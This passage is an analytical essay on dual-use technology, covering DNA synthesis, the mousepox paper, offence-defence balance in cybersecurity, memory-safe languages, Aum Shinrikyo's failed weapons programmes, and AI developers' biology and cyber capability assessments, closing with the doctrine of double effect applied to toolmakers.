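### Reading and writing DNA

Biologists read DNA by working out the order of its chemical letters, and write it by building a chosen sequence from scratch. Reading a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by the late 2010s. The price of writing DNA has also fallen a lot, but less steeply.

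Patients have gained a great deal from advances in biology. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and within days vaccine developers elsewhere were designing candidates from the sequence, without waiting for a sample of the virus. The first volunteer received an experimental dose in mid-March. Nielsen also mentions treatments made by altering viruses, including Zolgensma for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of children, and T-VEC for melanoma, a skin cancer.

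The ability to work without a sample also raises security concerns. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook University in New York reported making infectious poliovirus from its published sequence. Guarding the freezers that hold a virus is less effective if a skilled laboratory can rebuild the virus from its sequence. So far, though, the harm from cheap DNA is mostly hypothetical. The anthrax in the letters mailed in the United States in 2001 came from a laboratory's stock of bacteria, so the sender didn't need to synthesize any DNA.

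The 2001 mousepox result differs because the experimenters made the dangerous discovery themselves, by accident. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra wanted a virus that would make mice infertile, but the one they made killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, and the experiment didn't show that anyone could make smallpox more dangerous in the same way.

The debate that followed was partly about whether the mousepox paper should have been published. Critics thought that anyone who wanted to make a human virus more harmful could get ideas from it. Defenders replied that scientists could not prepare for a danger they had never heard of, and that much of the relevant knowledge was already in print. Publication was also part of the debate ten years later, when other scientists altered influenza viruses.

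The second of those replies raises the question of whether the team should have been surprised. Later in 2001, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in the same journal that earlier studies had made the result predictable. If they were right, the discovery was unintended but foreseeable, and the people planning the experiment did not act on a warning in the published research. A reviewer with no stake in mouse control might have noticed it, though the relevant studies are easier to pick out once the result is known.

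### How separable were the uses?

Farms and munitions works used the same ammonia, so no one could separate its uses by changing the product. Controlling the factories was more practical, because they were few, very large and hard to hide from an enemy. The French first bombed Oppau in May 1915, the month BASF began making concentrated nitric acid. A government that wanted fertiliser but no munitions could have enforced that choice at a handful of sites. But controlling factories gives good protection against private criminals and almost none against the state that controls them. Germany's government wanted both fertiliser and munitions, and outsiders could interfere only by blockade and bombing.

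Of these advances, programming languages are the hardest to restrict to legitimate uses. Payroll programs and worms depend on the same basic operations, such as copying data and comparing numbers, and users can copy a language freely, so there is no plant like Oppau to inspect. Legitimate and harmful uses of security-testing tools are a little easier to separate, since a court can at least check a contract to see which use was legitimate. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers keeps some of the control it would lose if users could copy the model, which is why Anthropic could limit access to Mythos Preview. That control may not last. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models that people can run on their own machines achieved competitive results in penetration testing.

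Harmful uses are easier to separate from beneficial ones in biology than in computing, at least for now. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, could leave some viruses out of its training data, although other people can add them later. Fortran's designers had nothing comparable to remove. A viral sequence also can't infect anyone until somebody with a laboratory, materials and considerable skill makes the virus.

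Foreseeing a harmful use did not make it possible to separate that use from the beneficial ones. Ostwald described the military importance of nitrogen ten years before Oppau opened, but this prevented nothing and, if anything, gave governments a reason to support the research. The mousepox team foresaw much less, yet their advance was the easiest to hold back because farmers and hospitals did not depend on it. A journal could have declined to print the one paper, though other scientists would then have missed its warning.

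## Does general progress help attackers more than defenders?

Most advances, like the mousepox paper, help both attackers and defenders, so the case for restraint depends on which side gains more. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think harmful actors start with an advantage, because destroying something is easier than creating or protecting it.

### Is harming easier than benefiting?

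In 2008 Persson and Savulescu pointed to the shooting at Virginia Tech, where one man killed 32 people within minutes, and wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they add a more ordinary example. Most of their readers have access to a car and live in a crowded area, and so could kill a number of people on any day by driving into a crowd. Few of these readers will ever be able to save that many people at once, because many lives would have to be under threat and the reader would have to happen to be in a position to stop it.

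Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards. A person stays alive only while many conditions hold, such as a beating heart and a supply of clean water. A killer needs to remove only one of them, whereas someone who wants to keep the person alive must keep all of them in place. Persson and Savulescu also conclude that killing someone does more harm than saving the same person would do good, because the killing is enough to take away the rest of the victim's life, while the rescue is only one of the countless things the rest of that life depends on.

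Persson and Savulescu's largest example is smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization eradicated it through a programme that ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to cover every country. They argue that a deliberate release of the virus could kill as many people much faster, and would take less medical knowledge than discovering a vaccine.

The bioethicist John Harris finds the whole claim implausible. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he answers the 2008 version with cases in which people save many lives very quickly. Someone who notices a fire in a school can raise the alarm in seconds. In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board, nine times the number killed at Virginia Tech. A nurse can give polio vaccine to 32 queueing children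 in about the time the Virginia Tech gunman took to kill 32 people. Vaccines took a long time to develop, but semi-automatic pistols did too. Harris adds that permanently ending a disease also saves the people who would have caught it later.

Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied such cases. Schuringa could save the passengers only because someone had brought a bomb on board, while the driver needs no such coincidence. They accept that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to charity, but they say this is possible only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built effective charities. For a fair comparison, they say, we should imagine "harm agencies" that would kill people just as cheaply in return for a donation, with no laws to stop them. A smallpox vaccine doesn't protect people from Ebola or a nuclear attack,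 and a defender has to deal with every such threat.

The replies are convincing about what one person can do on an ordinary day, but the claim that a killing outweighs a rescue is weaker. Persson and Savulescu define benefiting someone as making them better off than they would have been without the action. By that definition, someone who pulls a drowning child out of a pond gives the child the rest of its life, which is what a murderer would take away. There are more ways to kill than to rescue, but each rescue benefits the person as much as killing them would harm them.

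Harris also makes the good point that the benefit of eradication grows over time. Smallpox killed roughly four million people a year between 1900 and 1977. Even if ordinary vaccination would eventually have prevented most such deaths, eradication has been saving lives for nearly half a century.

### From single acts to general progress

Even if a single act of harm is easier than a single act of good, general progress may not favour harm, because a tool's overall effect also depends on how many people use it for each purpose. Nearly every driver could kill several people, but almost none do so deliberately. If one user in a million intends harm, that person must do about a million times as much harm as an ordinary user does good before the totals are equal. Few tools allow anything close to that, though a technology that let one person start a pandemic might.

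Institutions also stop many people from using their power to do harm. Persson and Savulescu observe that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. They set those institutions aside to compare harming and benefiting on equal terms. That is reasonable when comparing human abilities, but new tools enter a world that already has police and locked cockpit doors, so their effect in practice depends on whether such protections keep up with them.

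The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this but answer that people still harm others as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake, and that all three are more likely when harming is easy. A gang that locks a hospital's files, for example, harms patients as a means of getting money, with no particular wish to make them suffer. To say that almost all users are benign, we need evidence that few would deliberately harm others for any reason, not just that few would do so for its own sake. Side effects and mistakes can be just as serious, but they aren't misuse, and keeping a tool away from criminals does little to prevent them.

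Persson and Savulescu also write that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer is a counterexample, since about half of humanity depends on it. They could reply that nobody can feed four billion people in a single act, because it takes many factories and farmers working every year. Their claim is plausible if it is limited to what one person can do at one time, but it is false about the total effect of technology. Most of the benefits of general progress come from many people using it over a long time.

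Their conclusion is more modest than Harris took it to be. They say that scientific progress is worse "in one respect", because it makes the misuse of powerful weapons more likely. In later work they speculate that it has been worse overall since people gained the means to cause what they call Ultimate Harm, the end of all worthwhile life on Earth, and will remain so until people are morally fit to handle those means. Harris emphasises the harm done by delay, because people die every day of causes that faster science might have prevented. Short of Ultimate Harm, we cannot tell whether progress makes the world more dangerous from how easy it is to cause harm. We have to look at how particular advances affect attack and defence.

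### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much an advance helps attackers compared with defenders. The idea comes from military studies. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) describe it informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker needs $3 million worth of forces to take territory that the defender holds with $1 million worth, the ratio is three to one. They were answering critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured.

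There is no single answer to whether technology favours attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that there is a separate balance between attack and defence for each goal, form of conflict and set of opponents. Machine guns and barbed wire made it much harder to capture land in the First World War, but they did nothing to protect Germany from a naval blockade.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, tries to answer this question from the historical record. The rate of deaths in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite the change from swords to aircraft. Since the 1970s the cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold, yet cyberattacks threaten only a small part of the internet economy. Tabarrok suggests that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence because attackers need defence too. For example, hackers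 must protect their own computers.

This is some evidence against the view that progress steadily favours attack. But death rates are a poor measure of the balance, as several readers objected in the comments. Defence had a well-known advantage in the First World War, yet the death rate peaked. Another reader argued that people put valuable things online only if they think they can protect them. Online shopping depends on modern encryption, which outsiders generally cannot break. Without it there would be far less to steal, so the amount of cybercrime might be about the same even though defenders would be much worse off.

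### Who gains from published knowledge?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply the idea to individual pieces of research. They ask whether publishing a result will enable more misuse than it prevents, and list the factors that determine the answer.

Research helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Their ability to use it depends on whether they read and understand the research, and on how much else they need to cause harm. Attackers can sometimes use knowledge meant for defence, as when a description of a burglar alarm helps a burglar avoid it.

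Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Scientific insights are most useful to fairly capable attackers, while finished code also helps people with very little skill.

Defenders also gain less if they already had the knowledge or cannot use it. If the mousepox result was predictable, for example, the paper gave attackers less help and defenders less warning. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

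Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and many devices install the update automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw even if no one publishes it.

Knowledge about making dangerous viruses is different, because there may be no good defence to develop. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, decades of work had not produced a vaccine for HIV. Even a successful vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software update. Scientists developed the Covid vaccines unusually fast, but regulators first approved them for large-scale use about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and health workers then had to inject people one at a time.

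Locks have a similar problem. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building. Nuclear engineering is even worse for defenders, because the design of a machine for enriching uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe are mainly concerned with AI research. They think it favours defenders less than research on software flaws does, because people can use AI to exploit the way others normally deal with each other. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software update will stop employees from trusting a voice they recognise.

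Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out science's other benefits, such as economic growth and medical advances, which could make research well worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

Software fixes also reach fewer people than this comparison suggests. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many firms have got away with weak security because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks so cheap that this protection disappears. An advance that makes Google safer could then leave a hospital with old software worse off.

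### How more effort can reverse the balance

An advance that helps both sides equally can still change who wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with a simple model of a search for software flaws, in which an attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it. Suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides make the same effort, and each finds flaws at random.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker has, on average |
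|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

If each side finds *x* of the ten flaws, the attacker can expect to keep *x*(10 − *x*)/10 of them. At first, better search tools help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once both sides find more than half, further improvement helps the defender, until the defender finds all ten and the attacker has none left to use.

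The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other side finds. In practice, two sides with similar tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same reversal in a model of ground invasions, in which small armies leave gaps in a defensive line and large ones can fill them. The reversal happens when the defender can fully protect each weak point and eventually cover them all. Missile defence probably doesn't meet both conditions. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and interceptors work 80% of the time, about two out of ten missiles get through. With a hundred of each, about twenty get through, so equal growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

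Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later research. The advantage looks less likely to shift from attackers to defenders there than in software, because vaccines often protect people only partly and nobody can list every pathogen that might need one.

Firefox may be an example of the reversal. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, version 150 of the browser, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Anthropic model had led to only 22 security fixes in version 148. Mozilla's developers say that attackers used to have the advantage because they could put months of expert work into finding a single flaw, while defenders had to protect everything. If software can cheaply find any flaw an expert could, that advantage shrinks. The developers conclude that the number of flaws is finite and that they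 can now find them all.

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, assuming that they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Murphy and Stone's evidence suggests that many organisations don't meet that condition. The model found 271 flaws in Firefox, but we don't know how many remain, so nobody can be sure which row of the table Firefox has reached.

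Programmers also keep writing new code, with new flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue that grows as new ones arrive and shrinks as defenders remove them. If flaws arrive four times as fast, and AI makes both attackers and defenders four times as fast, the queue's typical length stays the same. If defenders don't speed up, it becomes much longer. Defenders therefore win outright only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. Mozilla's developers worry about this too, because AI-written code might become too complicated for people to understand.

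General progress may not speed up attackers and defenders equally, because the need to check a tool's quality holds back defenders but not attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors, where reliability is essential.

### Languages that prevent mistakes

Some general advances help programmers create fewer flaws. In C and C++, which are used to write much of the code in operating systems and browsers, programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. A small mistake can make a program write data outside the space reserved for it, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control. Memory-safe languages catch most such mistakes, either because the compiler rejects the faulty code or because the program stops before it does any damage. Rust is a memory-safe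 language that gives programmers about as much control as C++ does.

Google has been writing more and more of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

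Google achieved this without rewriting the whole system. Google (2024) explained that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, and that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit quickly by using a safer language for new code.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, which developers caught before release, in about five million lines. People have also had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the Rust code would have a fiftieth as many flaws per line as the C and C++ code.

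Safer code did not slow the developers down either. They spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and they undo medium-sized and large changes about a quarter as often when those are in Rust.

Criminals can use the programming language Rust, as the programmers behind the BlackCat ransomware did, and it may have made their program more reliable. But anyone who breaks into computers depends on other people's mistakes, and a language that helps everyone make fewer mistakes leaves intruders with fewer ways in. The same applies to a compiler that catches errors earlier. Such tools have dual use in the broad sense, but they probably help defenders far more than attackers.

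Rust doesn't prevent weak passwords, deceptive emails or errors in a program's logic, so break-ins may not fall as much as memory-safety flaws do. Old code is also expensive to replace. Mozilla did more than almost anyone to develop Rust, but its developers say they can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++. A hospital whose records system runs on 1990s code will gain very little from Rust until someone pays to replace it.

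## How much have harmful actors actually gained?

Shops have sold small camera drones for years, and the same drones can carry weapons. Rebels in Colombia began using them this way after seeing how armies used drones in Ukraine. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 77 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 2025. Deaths from terrorism there rose by 70% in 2025, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the victims would have lived if the rebels had used only guns and bombs.

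A tool's capabilities, its adoption by harmful actors and the resulting harm are three different things to measure. Engineers can often measure what a tool makes possible by testing it. Finding out what harmful actors have adopted takes police work or historical research. Measuring the resulting harm is much harder, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

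In *Power to the People*, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) argues that new technology has given ordinary people means of violence that only states used to have. Cronin distinguishes open technologies, which the public can buy, alter and put to new uses, from closed ones such as nuclear weapons, which governments keep to themselves.

Dynamite was openly available almost from the start. Armies found it too unstable for artillery, but Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and anarchists made bombs with it. Rival manufacturers soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to regulate a product that railways and mines depended on, as Boyd Brown recounts in a review of Cronin's book (Law, Avant and colleagues, *ISSF Roundtable XII-14*, 2021).

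The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov rifle in 1948, and Stalin's government would not export it even to North Korea during the Korean War. Khrushchev later supplied it to allies, and countries including China, Egypt and Poland began making their own. Rebels defeated state forces in 34.9% of wars between 1900 and 1949, and in 55% after 1950. Cronin thinks the rifle was one important reason for the rise.

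It is hard to say how important the Kalashnikov was to rebel victories. The European empires ended in the same decades, and both superpowers armed and paid rebels. A rebel victory also isn't always a harm, since some rebels had good reason to fight. Cronin also cites a 2006 estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year, but that figure includes people whose killers would otherwise have used a different gun.

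The Kalashnikov was designed as a weapon, so it is weaker evidence about general progress than dynamite, which miners and bombers bought for different purposes. Cronin compares dynamite with guncotton, ballistite and gelignite, other explosives that never caught on in the same way. Violent groups adopt only some of the tools that could help them. They prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to carry, and they also care about symbols, such as the Kalashnikov that appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah.

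Deborah Avant, another reviewer, objects that nearly all the features that attract violent groups to a technology also attract everyone else. Avant also criticises Cronin for neglecting what governments do with new technology. Cronin replies that the book is about groups outside government. That is a reasonable limit for one book, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous users. What governments do also affects the groups the book covers. The Kalashnikov, for example, reached so many rebels largely because a government chose to distribute it.

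### Aum Shinrikyo

A group can adopt a dangerous technology and still gain very little from it. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe the cult should hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons, and its senior members included a doctor and a man who had done doctoral research in virology.

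On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Jean Pascal Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin in Aum's possession to kill over four million people. That figure presumably assumes that every dose reaches someone, and the actual toll of 13 shows that it is a poor guide to how many people an attack will kill.

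Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme seems not to have been "especially successful", as Nielsen describes both it and the chemical programme. Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), and Philipp Bleek draws on their work in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Aum tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, using a vaccine strain for the anthrax, and sprayed tons of liquid from trucks and a rooftop, but the spraying apparently harmed nobody. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards.

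Lack of skill is one explanation. The head of the programme had trained in virology and lacked practical experience with bacteria. Much laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, who led the interview study, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can more easily work from instructions.

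Aum was also badly organised. Its leaders had short attention spans and gave little thought to technical difficulties, and they began mass production without evidence that they had a dangerous strain. Secrecy also hindered its work. The cult avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections because investigators might trace the purchase. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

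Bleek thinks Aum had so many problems that solving one would probably have left it stuck on the next. Better advice about bacteria, for example, would not have taught its members to spread the product effectively. But the authorities contributed little to Aum's failure. Neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the Tokyo underground. Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept.

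After the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these predictions roughly 25 years later, when no such attack had happened. The deadliest terrorist attack of the period, on 11 September 2001, used hijacked airliners.

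### Deaths from terrorism

More ordinary terrorism has not grown steadily with technology either. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 5,582 deaths in 2025, the lowest total in a series that goes back to 2007. That is down 28% from the year before and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. Smartphones, social media, cheap drones and AI chatbots all spread during those years, so other factors must have outweighed any help they gave terrorists.

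Terrorism deaths have mostly followed war. Since 2007, they have fallen by 99% in Iraq and 95% in Afghanistan, while the share in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, has grown from under 1% to more than half. Only 1% of the deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict. If technology were the main influence, we would expect more deaths in rich countries, where people have the most of it.

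Deaths from terrorism can fall even when terrorists aren't getting weaker. The institute says that jihadists in the Sahel have reduced their attacks on civilians because they want popular support in territory they recently captured. It also thinks the global improvement may be temporary.

Deaths from terrorism in Western countries rose by 280% in 2025, but only to 57, and a few attacks account for much of the increase. One attacker drove a truck into people in New Orleans, and two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Australia. Neither attack needed new technology. The internet may matter more before an attack than during it. The institute reports that radicalisation took 18 months on average in 2005 and can now take a few weeks, partly because of online propaganda. However, security services stopped 97% of plots involving minors between 2022 and 2025.

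Online recruitment can also be slow. Jennifer Spindel, reviewing Cronin's book in Law and colleagues, mentions an Islamic State agent who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman. Spindel takes this as a reason to doubt that digital technology will sharply increase how many people join such groups.

These statistics leave out a lot of harm, including online fraud, ransomware and violence by governments. We also can't tell from them how likely a very rare catastrophe is, because we would expect a run of years without one whether the risk was small or tiny.

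### A trial with 153 novices

For AI and biology, there is better evidence than historical trends. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

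The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Staff gave safety training but did not teach the methods, so participants had to work out what to do and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The language models were the leading ones at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

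The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

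So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. With the actual numbers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. The result suggests that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed without AI, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with it, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. The trial is good evidence against an enormous effect in mid-2025, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

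The trial's tasks were in some ways easier than what a harmful actor would face, because the trial supplied the building, equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the results may understate what AI can contribute, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and much more capable models have come out since.

The results also don't fully fit the idea that tacit skill is the main obstacle. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful source. Many more people failed at assembling DNA, for which the language models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Videos had apparently already taught some of the hands-on skill, and some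 of the AI's mistakes were in written information, which a better model could get right.

### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one only if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team needs to develop a new weapon.

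In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called the decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic placed that model between the same two thresholds. It treated the model as over the lower one partly as a precaution, saying it is difficult to be sure.

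For the September assessment, experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading expert. The model sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or presented guesses as facts, and people who knew the subject were more likely to notice these errors. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in their trial also had trouble recognising bad answers.

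In another exercise, teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had biologists from other fields. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest that AI can help a trained scientist work in an unfamiliar field, but the evidence is weak because there were only five teams and all used AI.

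Anthropic was also judging its own product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the conclusion about the higher threshold depends heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. One person's opinion can make a big difference in a group that small, as the chemists' ratings show.

These assessments measure what a model could do, but the public usually has access to less than that. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The same post cites American intelligence agencies' view that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes, which capable AI could speed up. A state can get round such a block in more ways than a private criminal can, including by building its own model.

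Developers report even greater capabilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rates the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The evidence about actual cybercrime is much thinner. Happe and colleagues found that harmful actors mostly use AI to speed up familiar work, but this finding is based on reports from AI companies, which cover only the misuse those companies noticed. The reports would not include criminals who run a free model on their own computers. Nobody has a good estimate of how much extra damage criminals have done with AI.

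### Will the missing skill stay missing?

One reading of this evidence is that general progress rarely removes the main obstacles to a harmful project. Such a project may need materials, money, secrecy and people who can work together, and a new tool usually helps with only some of these. Aum had plenty of money and some relevant education, but its biological weapons still failed. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, considers a similar argument about research in general, which depends on slow observation as well as intelligence. Nielsen expects very advanced AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks but accepts that new ones will appear.

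Nielsen also thinks that weapons of the kind Aum wanted are probably far easier to develop now than in Aum's time. In the 2025 essay, Nielsen argues that people who want to bring about an apocalypse have often been incompetent, and that Aum is well known because it was more competent than most. If incompetence has been protecting everyone else, a tool that makes such people more competent could remove that protection, and past safety would then be little guide to the future.

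Dynamite and the Kalashnikov gave people more destructive power, but neither could teach a virologist to work with bacteria or point out a mistake. The historical record of such tools is therefore poor evidence about a tool that can do both.

The objection is strongest in computing, where the work happens on a machine and the AI can do it directly. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and run experiments without attracting attention. Aum's disorganisation would still have been a problem with a better adviser, because a leader who changes plans on a whim can ignore good advice.

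The people with the most to gain are probably those who have some training but lack a particular skill, the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Aum's head of biology is a good example. Hong and colleagues' trial is little help in judging the risk from such people because its participants were novices working alone, and Anthropic's concern about well-resourced groups is based on a handful of expert opinions. We would learn more about this risk from a new trial with current models and scientists from neighbouring fields than from another ten years of terrorism statistics.

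## Is the maker of a general tool responsible for what others do with it?

Onel de Guzman wrote the ILOVEYOU worm in a scripting language that Microsoft supplied with Windows. De Guzman was clearly responsible for the worm, but it is less clear whether Microsoft shares the responsibility. The same question comes up whenever someone uses a general tool to do harm, even if the tool helps only a little.

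The question is hard partly because people mean different things by "responsible". Someone who calls Microsoft responsible may be blaming it for the damage, or may only mean that it should have considered misuse beforehand and needs a good reason for having gone ahead. A company can have to give such a reason without deserving blame, just as a surgeon must be able to justify every cut.

### "I didn't intend it"

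Philosophers often judge unintended harm by the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas held that a private person must never intend to kill anyone, but that people may defend themselves against an attacker. He reconciled these views by arguing that a person who fends off an attacker can intend only to stay alive, even if they foresee that the attacker will die.

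In a chapter for Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke gives the doctrine's traditional conditions for causing a harm that it would be wrong to intend:

1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

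Uniacke imagines a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver can avoid oncoming traffic and children on a crossing only by swerving left, towards a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The doctrine permits the swerve because the driver would still have achieved everything they wanted if the pedestrian escaped. It would not permit the same swerve to save a dog, because the fourth condition requires the benefit to be in proportion to the harm.

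The developers of a compiler can meet all four conditions. Writing a compiler is harmless in itself, and they would be happy if criminals never used it. Hospitals' use of the compiler to build software doesn't depend on anyone using it to write malware, and the benefits to millions of honest programmers are huge. The developers of a program that did little except break into computers would find the fourth condition much harder to meet.

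But under the doctrine, the driver is still responsible for the pedestrian. Uniacke says the driver must take the danger seriously and be able to justify the swerve, and should at least sound the horn. So a toolmaker who relies on the doctrine has to prevent whatever misuse they reasonably can without giving up the good uses.

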